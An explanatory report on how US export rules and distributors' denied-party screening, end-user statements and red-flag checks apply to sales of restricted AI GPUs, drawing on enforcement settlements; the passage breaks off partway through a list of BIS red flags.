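# Export-compliance screening by electronics distributors as a record of who buys restricted GPUs

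## Who sells restricted GPUs and what US export rules ask of the seller

Export-compliance screening is the check a company runs on a foreign buyer before shipping goods whose export its government controls. In the United States, the duty to screen comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Since 2022, the EAR have covered the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run most AI models. A restricted GPU is a graphics or AI processor, or a server containing one, that needs a US export license for at least some destinations or buyers.

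Companies that export restricted GPUs have to check buyers against government lists, establish who will use the goods, and keep the records for at least five years. The government imposed these duties to stop forbidden sales, not to track hardware, but they have produced a large body of private records of who bought what. The trade is also growing fast. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

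BIS now writes "advanced SI semiconductors" for the same hardware it called AI chips in earlier rules. The change follows from an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to all executive agencies, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some of them still using "AI". Outside government, "AI" remains the usual word.

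### From Nvidia to the user

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the foundries TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. Nvidia sells to partners including server makers, add-in board makers, system integrators and distributors. Distributors buy chips, cards or servers from makers and resell them to other businesses. Large cloud companies and AI developers can also buy directly from Nvidia.

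Suppose Nvidia sells eight H200 GPUs to a server maker in Texas. The server maker builds them into one machine and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Malaysia, which installs it for a local company. Each seller has a contract with the next buyer and often with no one further down the chain. In this example, only the reseller deals with the company that uses the machine.

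In practice, companies higher in the chain may know who the end user is. Nvidia's engineers sometimes help large end users directly, so the company may know a user well even if it never sold to that user directly. A server maker may also ask a distributor whom an order is for, but it then depends on what the companies lower in the chain choose to pass on.

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much information about end customers gets lost. *Segment Information*, a note to its financial statements for the year to January 2026, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of all revenue. Nvidia sorts its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them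 presumably manufacturers that build servers for others, brought in $42.3 billion. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from those customers came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. That leaves up to about $10 billion of sales for which the note gives no end customer's region. Even Nvidia, which designs the chips, had to estimate where the end customers were, and did so only by broad region, though its export staff may well know more than the note discloses.

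### Exports, reexports and the names on the papers

US export rules apply to the imaginary server at three points. Its shipment from Texas to Singapore is an export. The distributor's shipment from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport, which means moving a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. The reseller's handover to the local company is an in-country transfer, which means a change of user or use within one foreign country. The EAR can require a license for any of the three, so a distributor in Singapore can break US law by selling to a firm in Malaysia without one.

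The rules cover many servers that never enter the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US controls if its maker used certain American technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing items. If the server maker had been in Taiwan, the distributor in Singapore would still have had to follow the EAR.

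US rules define exports mostly by physical movement. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has long also counted software that someone sends abroad or makes available for download there. Until November 2026, however, BIS left remote use of a chip in a foreign data center largely outside the controls.

Export papers distinguish four parties abroad:

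- The purchaser is the party that contracts to buy the goods.
- An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, handles the goods on the way and acts for someone else.
- The ultimate consignee is the party that the export papers name as final recipient of the shipment.
- The end user is the party that receives the goods and actually uses them.

One company can fill several of these roles. If the Malaysian firm had bought the server directly from Texas, it would have been the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user, and one name on the papers would have identified all three. A distributor that buys for stock is the purchaser, and it may also be listed as the ultimate consignee because nobody has ordered the server when it ships. "Ultimate" then refers only to the end of that shipment, even though the server will be sold twice more.

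### Which chips the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code for each entry on its control list. The main entry for AI chips is 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the thresholds for this entry, which are based on total processing performance (TPP).

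| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Somewhat weaker chips: a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors |
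| 4A090 | Computers, assemblies and components that contain a chip at the level of 3A090.a or 3A090.b |
| ".z" items | Products that belong under another entry, such as encryption equipment, but that also reach those levels |

Modern servers usually have built-in encryption, which has its own entries on the control list, so a GPU server may carry the code 5A992.z instead of 4A090. Without the ".z", a seller could have treated it like an ordinary office server.

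The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so a seller can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits has a value of 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the threshold. If a chip has several processing units, their values add up, and if it reaches different values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

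Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, for example, lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high.

TPP of the H200 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This is more than three times the threshold. The server with eight of them has a combined TPP of about 127,000. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of August 2026, a license applicant had to state the combined TPP of each item for export.

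Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. The controls use it to cover smaller chips that have a TPP below 4,800 but a lot of computing power for their size. BIS exempts chips below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The fastest gaming cards exceed 4,800, so they are controlled too, though license exceptions exist for them.

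### When a sale needs a license

No GPU is forbidden everywhere, and whether a sale needs a US export license depends on the item, the destination, where the buyer is headquartered and the end use.

The item is easy to check because the manufacturer publishes the numbers and usually the ECCN. The seller checks the destination against the country groups in the EAR. The strongest chips need a license for export to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia's annual report mentions Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as other countries in the three groups. Since November 2026, the requirement has also covered five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of goods to a user or country other than the one authorized or declared.

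Even when the delivery address is permitted, a license is also necessary if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, a server for a data center in Germany needs a license if the German firm's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The distributor therefore has to know who owns its customer, which a delivery address or local company registration may not show.

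End use is harder still, because it lies in the future. The EAR restrict chips for certain supercomputers and, since November 2026, for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. Much depends on "knowledge", which under the EAR means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. A seller who ignores known facts can have knowledge in this sense. The use can also change after the sale, and the Texan server maker's file would contain nothing about that change. Morrison Foerster point out that the new control then applies even if whoever now has the hardware took no part in the original transaction.

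A seller can look up the item, but must learn the other facts largely from the buyer or from people who know the buyer. The record can therefore be wrong about those facts even when the paperwork looks complete.

### How the controls developed

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this policy, until then applied to individual companies, into a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, the computers containing them, and supercomputers in China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 and created the ".z" paragraphs. It also extended licensing to many more countries and to buyers elsewhere with a parent company in a D:5 country.

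In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It also placed controls on the model weights of certain advanced AI systems, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officers not to apply it, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

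US export policy toward China tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government required a license for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and named the H200 as an example. Nvidia received a license for small amounts of H200s the next month, but had earned nothing from the license when it published its annual report.

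The current rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the controls based on country group and headquarters, and added the controls on remote use and on the five countries. BIS also told chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or a D:5 country.

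### The seller's file

Under these rules, a distributor has three duties. It must screen the parties by comparing the names and addresses in the transaction with the government's lists of restricted parties. It must establish who the end user is, and where and for what purpose they will use the goods. Sellers commonly ask for a signed statement on these points, and they must inquire further if something about the sale looks wrong. Finally, the distributor must keep the records for at least five years.

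A distributor does most of this work before the goods leave the warehouse. The resulting file is evidence that the seller had good reason at the time to believe the sale was lawful. A license may set conditions on how the buyer installs or uses the hardware, but the three basic duties do not require a distributor to visit the buyer later and count the machines. In the example, the server maker, the distributor and the reseller would each hold a file about their own customer, in three different countries, and nobody would routinely combine them. Even if all three files were complete and honest, only the reseller's would be about the company that uses the server. Prosecutions, penalties and inspections can help determine whether a file made to justify a sale also shows where the card ended up.

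## Denied-party screening: how names are checked and what the check misses

Denied-party screening is the seller's check of names against government lists. Most distributors use software that does this in seconds. BIS recommends screening in its guidance but prescribes no particular method. In practice a seller can hardly skip it, because a company that ships to a listed party without the required license can be liable even if it did not know about the listing.

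### The lists

Three US departments keep lists of restricted parties: Commerce, State and Treasury. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines them in one free, searchable file, which refreshes every morning. These are the lists that matter most to a hardware seller:

| List | Who is on it | What a match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Foreign parties that BIS links to activities against US national security or foreign policy | A license for the items named in the entry, which BIS usually refuses |
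| Denied Persons List (Commerce) | People and companies that have lost their export privileges | No dealings that would violate the denial order |
| Military End User List (Commerce) | Foreign military end users | A license for a specified set of items |
| Unverified List (Commerce) | Parties that BIS has been unable to verify | The seller must resolve the doubt before it ships |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List (Treasury) | People and companies under US sanctions | US companies generally may not deal with them at all |
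| Nonproliferation and arms-trade lists (State) | Parties under weapons-related sanctions or barred from the arms trade | Depends on the sanction |

BIS puts a party on the Unverified List when it cannot complete an end-use check, a visit by US officials to confirm that exported goods are in the declared location and used for the declared purpose.

A match does not always block a sale. For example, one Treasury list restricts dealings in the longer-term debt of certain Russian companies, which has little bearing on the sale of a server. The International Trade Administration therefore tells users to look up the official entry before acting on a match.

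The Entity List is usually the most important list for GPU sellers. BIS first published it in 1997 to name parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds for listing. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the license requirement applies if a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user. A listed freight forwarder is therefore enough to require a license. The Entity List includes no US persons, so a buyer in the United States that plans to export the cards will not be on it, though it may be on another list.

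### A screening run

Suppose the distributor in Singapore receives an order from the reseller in Malaysia. An employee enters the reseller as purchaser, then the freight forwarder, the ultimate consignee and the end user. Some companies also enter directors, owners and banks. If the reseller has not said who will use the server, the employee leaves the end-user field empty or enters the reseller's name again.

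The software first normalizes the names, typically by changing all letters to lower case, removing punctuation and accents, and treating "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. It also has to transliterate names written in other scripts or compare them in the original, and transliteration can produce several spellings of one name. For example, people from mainland China usually spell the surname 張 as Zhang, while people from Hong Kong spell it as Cheung.

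Next comes approximate or "fuzzy" matching, which finds names that are similar but not identical. The search in the Consolidated Screening List counts the changes needed to turn one word into another. In the International Trade Administration's example, "star" is one change away from "stir", "stars" and "tar". A simple way to turn this count into a score is:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

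Zhang and Cheung are three changes apart, and the longer name has six letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Zhang and Zheng are only one change apart, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The formula therefore ranks Zheng, a different surname, above Cheung, a variant spelling of Zhang. Screening software can compensate with tables of known variants, and many entries on the government lists include aliases. The restrictions on an Entity List party are the same under any of its listed aliases.

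The company sets a threshold, and any match score above it produces an alert. A reviewer must then decide whether the customer is the listed party. BIS suggests comparing addresses, corporate officers, business activities and contact details. If these show that the customer is a different company, the reviewer clears the alert. Otherwise, the seller should hold the order, because BIS treats a near match as a red flag, meaning a sign of a possible illegal sale that the seller must look into.

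A screening result can go out of date quickly, because BIS may list a company the day after the distributor approves it. A careful distributor therefore screens again before each shipment or reruns its whole customer file whenever the lists change.

A good log stores the names the employee entered, the date, the version of the lists, the alerts and their scores, and the reviewer's decision and reason. If the system stores only "passed", nobody can later tell which names it compared.

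### What the error rates mean

A hypothetical distributor with 10,000 customers illustrates what such a system can and cannot find. Ten customers are listed parties that order under their own names. Another ten are front buyers, unlisted companies that purchase in their own names to hide the real recipient. The software flags 90% of listed names (its sensitivity) and 2% of unlisted names (its false-alarm rate). All these figures are illustrative.

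| Customers | Number | Flagged on average | Passed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed parties using their own names | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unlisted front buyers | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Everyone else | 9,980 | 199.6 | 9,780.4 |

The software raises about 209 alerts, and nine of them are correct. A reviewer has to work through about 23 alerts for each listed party found, and may become careless after the first hundred. The distributor could lower the threshold to catch more listed parties. If that raised the sensitivity to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, the reviewer would face about 510 alerts and find, on average, one more listed party.

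Neither setting helps against front buyers. The software flags a front only if its name happens to resemble a listed one, which is just as likely for an honest company. Fronts make up 0.1% of customers before screening and 0.1% of those who pass, so passing is practically no evidence that a buyer is not a front. Screening works much better against listed parties that use their own names, whose share falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

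The example probably overstates how well screening works. A company that knows it is on the Entity List has a reason not to order under its own name, so real customers may include more fronts than listed companies. Screening still forces such a company to find or create a front, which takes time and money and may leave other traces.

### Failures in the settlement papers

US agencies publish the details when a company settles a case over screening. The best-documented cases are not about AI chips, but the screening method is the same. Several come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions.

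Screening can miss a listed company over a difference as simple as capital letters and periods, as happened at Apple. In February 2015 OFAC put SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps in Apple's App Store, on the SDN List as a narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its app developers the same day but found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later explained that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own system with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix means a limited liability company. A program that counts capital letters and periods would treat the names as six changes apart, but normalizing them first makes them identical.

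Apple had other information that could have identified SIS. The address in its records matched the one on the list. It also had the full name of SIS's majority owner, whom OFAC had listed too, but Apple screened only "developers" and its records listed him as an "account administrator". Two months after the listing, Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to a company that had been formed a few days after the listing. When Apple noticed SIS in February 2017, it stopped paying the SIS account but continued to pay the newer company for the transferred apps. Apple paid $466,912 to settle and changed its software to match names despite differences in spelling, capitalization and company suffixes.

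Spelling was also a problem at Amazon, where the software did not flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is in Crimea, which is under US sanctions. But OFAC (2020) also found several hundred cases where the software missed correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List. Even an exact comparison would have found those, so better fuzzy matching would not have been enough to prevent them. According to OFAC, the system had not fully analyzed the relevant customer and transaction data. The orders were mostly for cheap retail goods, worth about $269,000 in total, and Amazon paid $134,523. OFAC suggested that companies test their systems routinely. A company can do this by entering names from the list and checking whether an alert appears.

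Microsoft's case is closer to the GPU trade because the company sold software through distributors and resellers. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, involving sales and services worth about $12.1 million. Microsoft's screening did not recognize listed parties' names in Cyrillic or Chinese, the scripts many customers in Russia and China had used. It also missed companies owned by listed parties and did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers in Microsoft's separate databases. In some cases Microsoft was late to screen existing customers after OFAC changed the list.

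Better software could not have solved all of this. In some sales programs, Microsoft's distributors and resellers did not give it complete or accurate information about end customers, so it had no reliable name to screen. Some employees also appear to have bypassed the check. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company, employees in Russia used a pseudonym for the subsidiary and the orders went through. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes similar conduct involving the Entity List, in which employees ordered licenses for a listed Russian institution in the names of unlisted parties.

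GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, had screening software that worked as intended but missed a restricted company because the company's name was in the wrong field. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) traces the error to February 2020, when a Chinese customer asked GlobalFoundries to send its wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a company that packages and tests chips. The software screened the "sold to" and "ship to" fields. An employee should have entered SJ Semiconductor under "ship to", but the customer was listed there instead. BIS added SJ Semiconductor to the Entity List in December 2020, and over the next two years GlobalFoundries sent it 74 shipments worth $17.1 million without a license. All 74 had SJ Semiconductor's name in the address field, which the software did not screen.

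A second GlobalFoundries customer used the same packaging company, and its orders listed SJ Semiconductor in the correct field. The software blocked those shipments, and GlobalFoundries applied for and received a license. For more than a year, it shipped to SJ Semiconductor both with and without a license. BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000. According to the charging letter, each of the 74 unlicensed shipments also led to an inaccurate export filing, so the error entered the government's data.

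Sometimes a sale goes ahead even though a listed name is on the order. Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) reports that "SMSC", an alias on the Entity List for a subsidiary of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, appeared on both the purchase order and Solventum's internal order form. BIS found that Solventum actually knew of the connection. The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.6 million. The settlement also covers a January 2021 transfer to another Chinese company, which BIS had listed only the month before.

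These cases cannot show how often screening fails. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and GlobalFoundries all reported their own violations, so the public record of settlements overrepresents mistakes that a company can find in its own data and omits front buyers that nobody notices.

### Screening addresses

A company can change its name more easily than its premises, so BIS also wants sellers to compare addresses. If a customer shares an address with a listed party, the seller has to verify that the two are different companies and that the customer will not pass the goods on. Since June 2024, BIS has also put some addresses on the Entity List without any company name. The license requirement stated in the entry applies to every party at such an address.

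The first eight of these addresses were in Hong Kong. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024), BIS said they belonged to service providers, such as temporary offices, which shell companies had repeatedly used to buy or ship controlled goods illegally. This kind of entry can catch a front buyer whose name officials have never seen. If three of the ten fronts in the example above used listed addresses, a good address check would find those three, which the name check would probably miss. The address check would also stop any honest company in the same office until BIS granted it a license.

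Addresses are hard to compare. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (2024) tells sellers to treat "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" in the same building as a match, and to assume a match whenever they cannot confidently rule one out. To search the Consolidated Screening List by address, however, a user has to leave the name blank and turn off fuzzy name search. An industry official also told a BIS advisory committee in June 2024 that their company did not always collect addresses at the point of sale.

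Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, ran into trouble within a week of the change. According to BIS's February 2026 *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, FLIR's parent company, Teledyne, asked its software vendor soon after the new rule whether the program would screen for the address-only entries. The vendor said it knew about them and was working on it. Between June and December 2024, Teledyne FLIR exported cameras to one of the eight addresses eight times. An employee first noticed an alert for that address in February 2025, and the company reported the shipments to BIS. It paid $1 million in a settlement that also covered 11 older, unrelated violations.

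Teledyne had asked the right question but still shipped because it relied on a vendor for the contents of its check. CM Trade Law's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) advises exporters to confirm that their provider covers such entries and warns that these often need manual review.

For AI chips, BIS recommends checks beyond the lists. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's summary of BIS guidance from May 2025, mentions checking when the customer was incorporated and whether its address is a home, a mail center or a virtual office. The date of incorporation might have made Apple suspicious of the company that took over the apps from SIS.

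### The 50% rule

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the companies named on it. Its restrictions extend to a listed company's branch offices, which are legally part of the company, but do not automatically apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary, which is a different legal person even if the listed company wholly owns it.

In September 2025, BIS changed this with the Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions on a listed party to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50%. For example, the rule covers a reseller owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers A and therefore B, although the listed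 company's indirect stake in B is only a quarter.

BIS argued that the old approach made evasion too easy. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary, which could buy freely until BIS found and listed it. That took time, and the company could then set up another. BIS also pointed out that Treasury had long applied a 50% rule to the SDN List, so exporters should already be checking ownership, and that commercial vendors sell this kind of analysis. Microsoft's settlement gives some support to both points. OFAC had held the company responsible for missing firms owned by sanctioned parties, and Microsoft later did extensive ownership research.

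Companies objected that they often cannot find out who owns a customer. The law firm Fenwick, in *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025), noted the difficulty for businesses without ready access to ownership information. In the rule itself, BIS acknowledged that ownership structures are opaque in some jurisdictions, that accurate data is hard to get, and that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer name every foreign company subject to Entity List restrictions. But it still made exporters strictly liable for mistakes. A seller who knew that a listed party held shares in the customer but could not determine the percentage would have to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception that applied.

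The objection is a strong complaint about cost and fairness, particularly for small distributors, but a weaker argument for the old standard, which let a seller supply a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary even when the ownership was public. However, the 50% rule would do little to stop sales to a front company whose registered owners have no visible link to a listed party.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce as well. BIS said it had not yet considered the public comments on the rule, so it has not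 answered the objection about poor data.

In the meantime, the old standard applies. BIS encourages extra checks when a customer is affiliated with a listed party. An affiliate that acts as a front for a listed company is probably breaking the law. Treasury's own 50% rule remains in force.

The suspension matters less for restricted GPUs than for most goods. Their distributors must check ownership anyway, because the controls already cover buyers with an ultimate parent in China, listed or not. The suspended rule would mainly add companies whose listed owners are based elsewhere, and joint ventures in which a listed Chinese company holds half the shares but isn't the ultimate parent.

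### What a screening log proves

A complete log can prove that a seller compared certain names with a certain version of the lists on a certain day, and that the software found no match or a reviewer cleared the alert. This is useful evidence of the seller's care but much weaker evidence about the buyer. It shows that the name in the system did not closely resemble a listed name, but the buyer could still be owned by a listed company, acting for one or planning to resell to one.

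The order data behind the log can be more useful than the screening result. Apple had the address of SIS and the name of its owner, and GlobalFoundries had the name SJ Semiconductor in 74 orders that passed screening. A later search of those files with better software could have found them. After discovering its problems, Microsoft reviewed thousands of past transactions, researched who owned its customers and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence. If BIS lists a buyer of AI chips next year, distributors could likewise search their old orders for its name, address and directors.

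However, a later search can find only what somebody entered at the time. If the distributor in Singapore bought the server for stock, better matching will not find the Malaysian user in the Texan manufacturer's file. The distributor can add the name to its own file only by asking the reseller who the server is for.

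## End-user statements and the duty to question them

Distributors usually ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration in which the buyer or recipient states who will use the goods, where and for what. There is no standard form for most sales, so many companies write their own. For AI chips, BIS suggested a set of questions in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A seller can check some of the answers before it ships, but has to take others on trust.

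### The fields of a statement

Suppose the reseller in Malaysia passes on a statement from a local hospital group, signed by a director. The group declares that it will use the eight-GPU server in its own data center near Kuala Lumpur to analyze medical scans and will not resell the server.

| Field | How the distributor can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| User | Company register, business license, website, screening | Whether the company is buying for someone else |
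| Site | Maps, a call to the data center, a visit | Whether the server arrives and stays there |
| Purpose | Comparison with the user's business and the size of the order | What the server will actually run |
| Promise not to resell | The buyer's record on earlier orders, if there is one | Whether the buyer will keep the promise |
| Signature | A call to the company on a number found independently | Whether the signatory is telling the truth |

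The user's identity is the easiest part of an end-user statement to check. BIS suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business license and for the headquarters locations of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parent companies. A company register is good evidence because a public official keeps it rather than the buyer. But a front buyer is often a properly registered company, and the register does not show whom it is buying for.

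BIS suggests asking for both the delivery address and the installation address, since a server may go to a warehouse first. A visit before shipment can confirm that a buyer such as a hospital group has a server room with enough power, but not that the server will be installed there.

The distributor can only judge whether the buyer's stated purpose is plausible. A hospital group may well need one server with restricted GPUs, but would have trouble explaining an order for 500. Even an honest answer is little evidence of how the server will be used later, because a server that analyzes medical scans can also train a language model.

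A distributor cannot confirm a promise not to resell before it ships the goods. The promise's value is mostly legal. If the hospital group sells the server anyway, the distributor can show that it had not agreed to the resale. The signature identifies who took responsibility for the answers. BIS suggests recording the signatory's title, phone number and email address, and looking for mismatches, such as a phone number from a country other than the customer's.

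### Which statements the law requires

The EAR require signed statements mainly in support of license applications, and only for some goods and destinations. The eCFR's *§ 748.9 Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications* requires supporting documents for certain applications for mainland China and Hong Kong, some firearms shipments within the Americas, and a class of major military equipment. BIS can also demand a supporting document for any other application.

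The best-known US form is BIS-711, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. For destinations outside China, eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires it only for military equipment. An application to send GPU servers to Malaysia therefore needs a BIS-711 only if BIS asks for one.

The buyer can fill in the form or write a letter with the same contents, which BIS lists in Supplement No. 3 to Part 748. The buyer describes its business, its relationship with the applicant and what it will do with the goods, and must say so if it does not know something. On the form, it cannot name a bank or freight forwarder as ultimate consignee. The signatory must have personal knowledge of the facts and control over the goods, and may not delegate the signature. BIS accepts preprinted details, such as a letterhead, but does not treat them as evidence of the signatory's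 identity or the end use.

An end-user statement is less informative when the buyer is a reseller. When the statement is a letter, a reseller can declare that it will sell the goods for use in a named country without naming its customers. One statement can also support several license applications over four years. The buyer must send a new one if the facts or its intentions change, but the seller depends on the buyer to do so.

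For mainland China, the Ministry of Commerce issues the end-user statement. Under BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*, an applicant generally needs one for any computer that requires a license, and for other licensed goods worth more than $50,000 in total. The statement names the importer, end user and end use, and carries the ministry's seal. This gives the seller a signature from someone other than the buyer, though the ministry is part of the government whose access to chips the United States is trying to limit.

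An exemption covers encryption products under entry 5A002. Some GPU servers have the code 5A002.z, so the exemption's wording may cover them too.

If a license applicant knows something about the end user that contradicts any of these signed statements, the regulation requires it to tell BIS.

When a sale needs no license, a seller that asks for an end-user statement is usually following its own policy or BIS's advice. BIS recommends that sellers of AI chips get a statement before doing business with new customers, at home or abroad. Such a statement is legally voluntary, but a buyer who refuses to sign one may lose the order.

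### When a seller may believe the buyer

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller can generally accept a customer's statement if nothing in the information that reaches the company looks suspicious. It has no duty to "go behind" the statement. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire and reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If the concern remains, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for example in a license application.

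A seller also may not avoid red flags by shutting out information, a practice BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. BIS would usually treat such a policy as a reason for a harsher penalty.

An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. If a salesperson in Singapore hears over lunch that the servers will go on to Shenzhen, the distributor may have "knowledge" of the diversion, even if its compliance department holds a signed statement listing a hospital in Kuala Lumpur as the end user.

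The EAR do not give a percentage for the "high probability" that counts as knowledge. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to use this part of the definition in future enforcement, and called judgments about how much checking is enough "inherently subjective".

Thea Kendler, a former BIS assistant secretary, pointed out in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* that BIS can penalize companies that did not know they were breaking the rules. This strict liability applies to civil penalties, while a criminal conviction requires a willful violation.

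The effect of a false statement therefore depends on the rule the sale comes under:

| | License required because of the destination or the buyer's headquarters | License required only if the seller knows of a forbidden end use |
|---|---|---|
| The seller had no reason for doubt | Violation, with a civil penalty possible | Normally no violation |
| The seller ignored red flags | Violation, probably with a higher penalty | BIS may infer knowledge and find a violation |

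As Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the license requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, wherever those subsidiaries are. If a buyer in Germany names a German parent company but its real parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, a sale without a license breaks the rule even if the distributor believed the end-user statement.

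In that case, the signed statement is evidence that the distributor took care, which may reduce the penalty. The statement would help much less if the distributor had ignored red flags, because it would show that somebody had asked the right question and accepted a doubtful answer. According to a law firm quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025), a BIS official said the agency planned "more significant penalties" where there were red flags or the exporter's checks were inadequate.

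### The red flags for AI chips

BIS has a general list of red flags, such as a customer who declines routine installation or a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. In May 2025 it added eleven for AI chips:

1. The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
2. The customer did receive some before then, but its purchases rose significantly afterwards.
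3. The customer gives a home address and no other place of use, for more chips than a person would need.
4. The customer or the company at the delivery address has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
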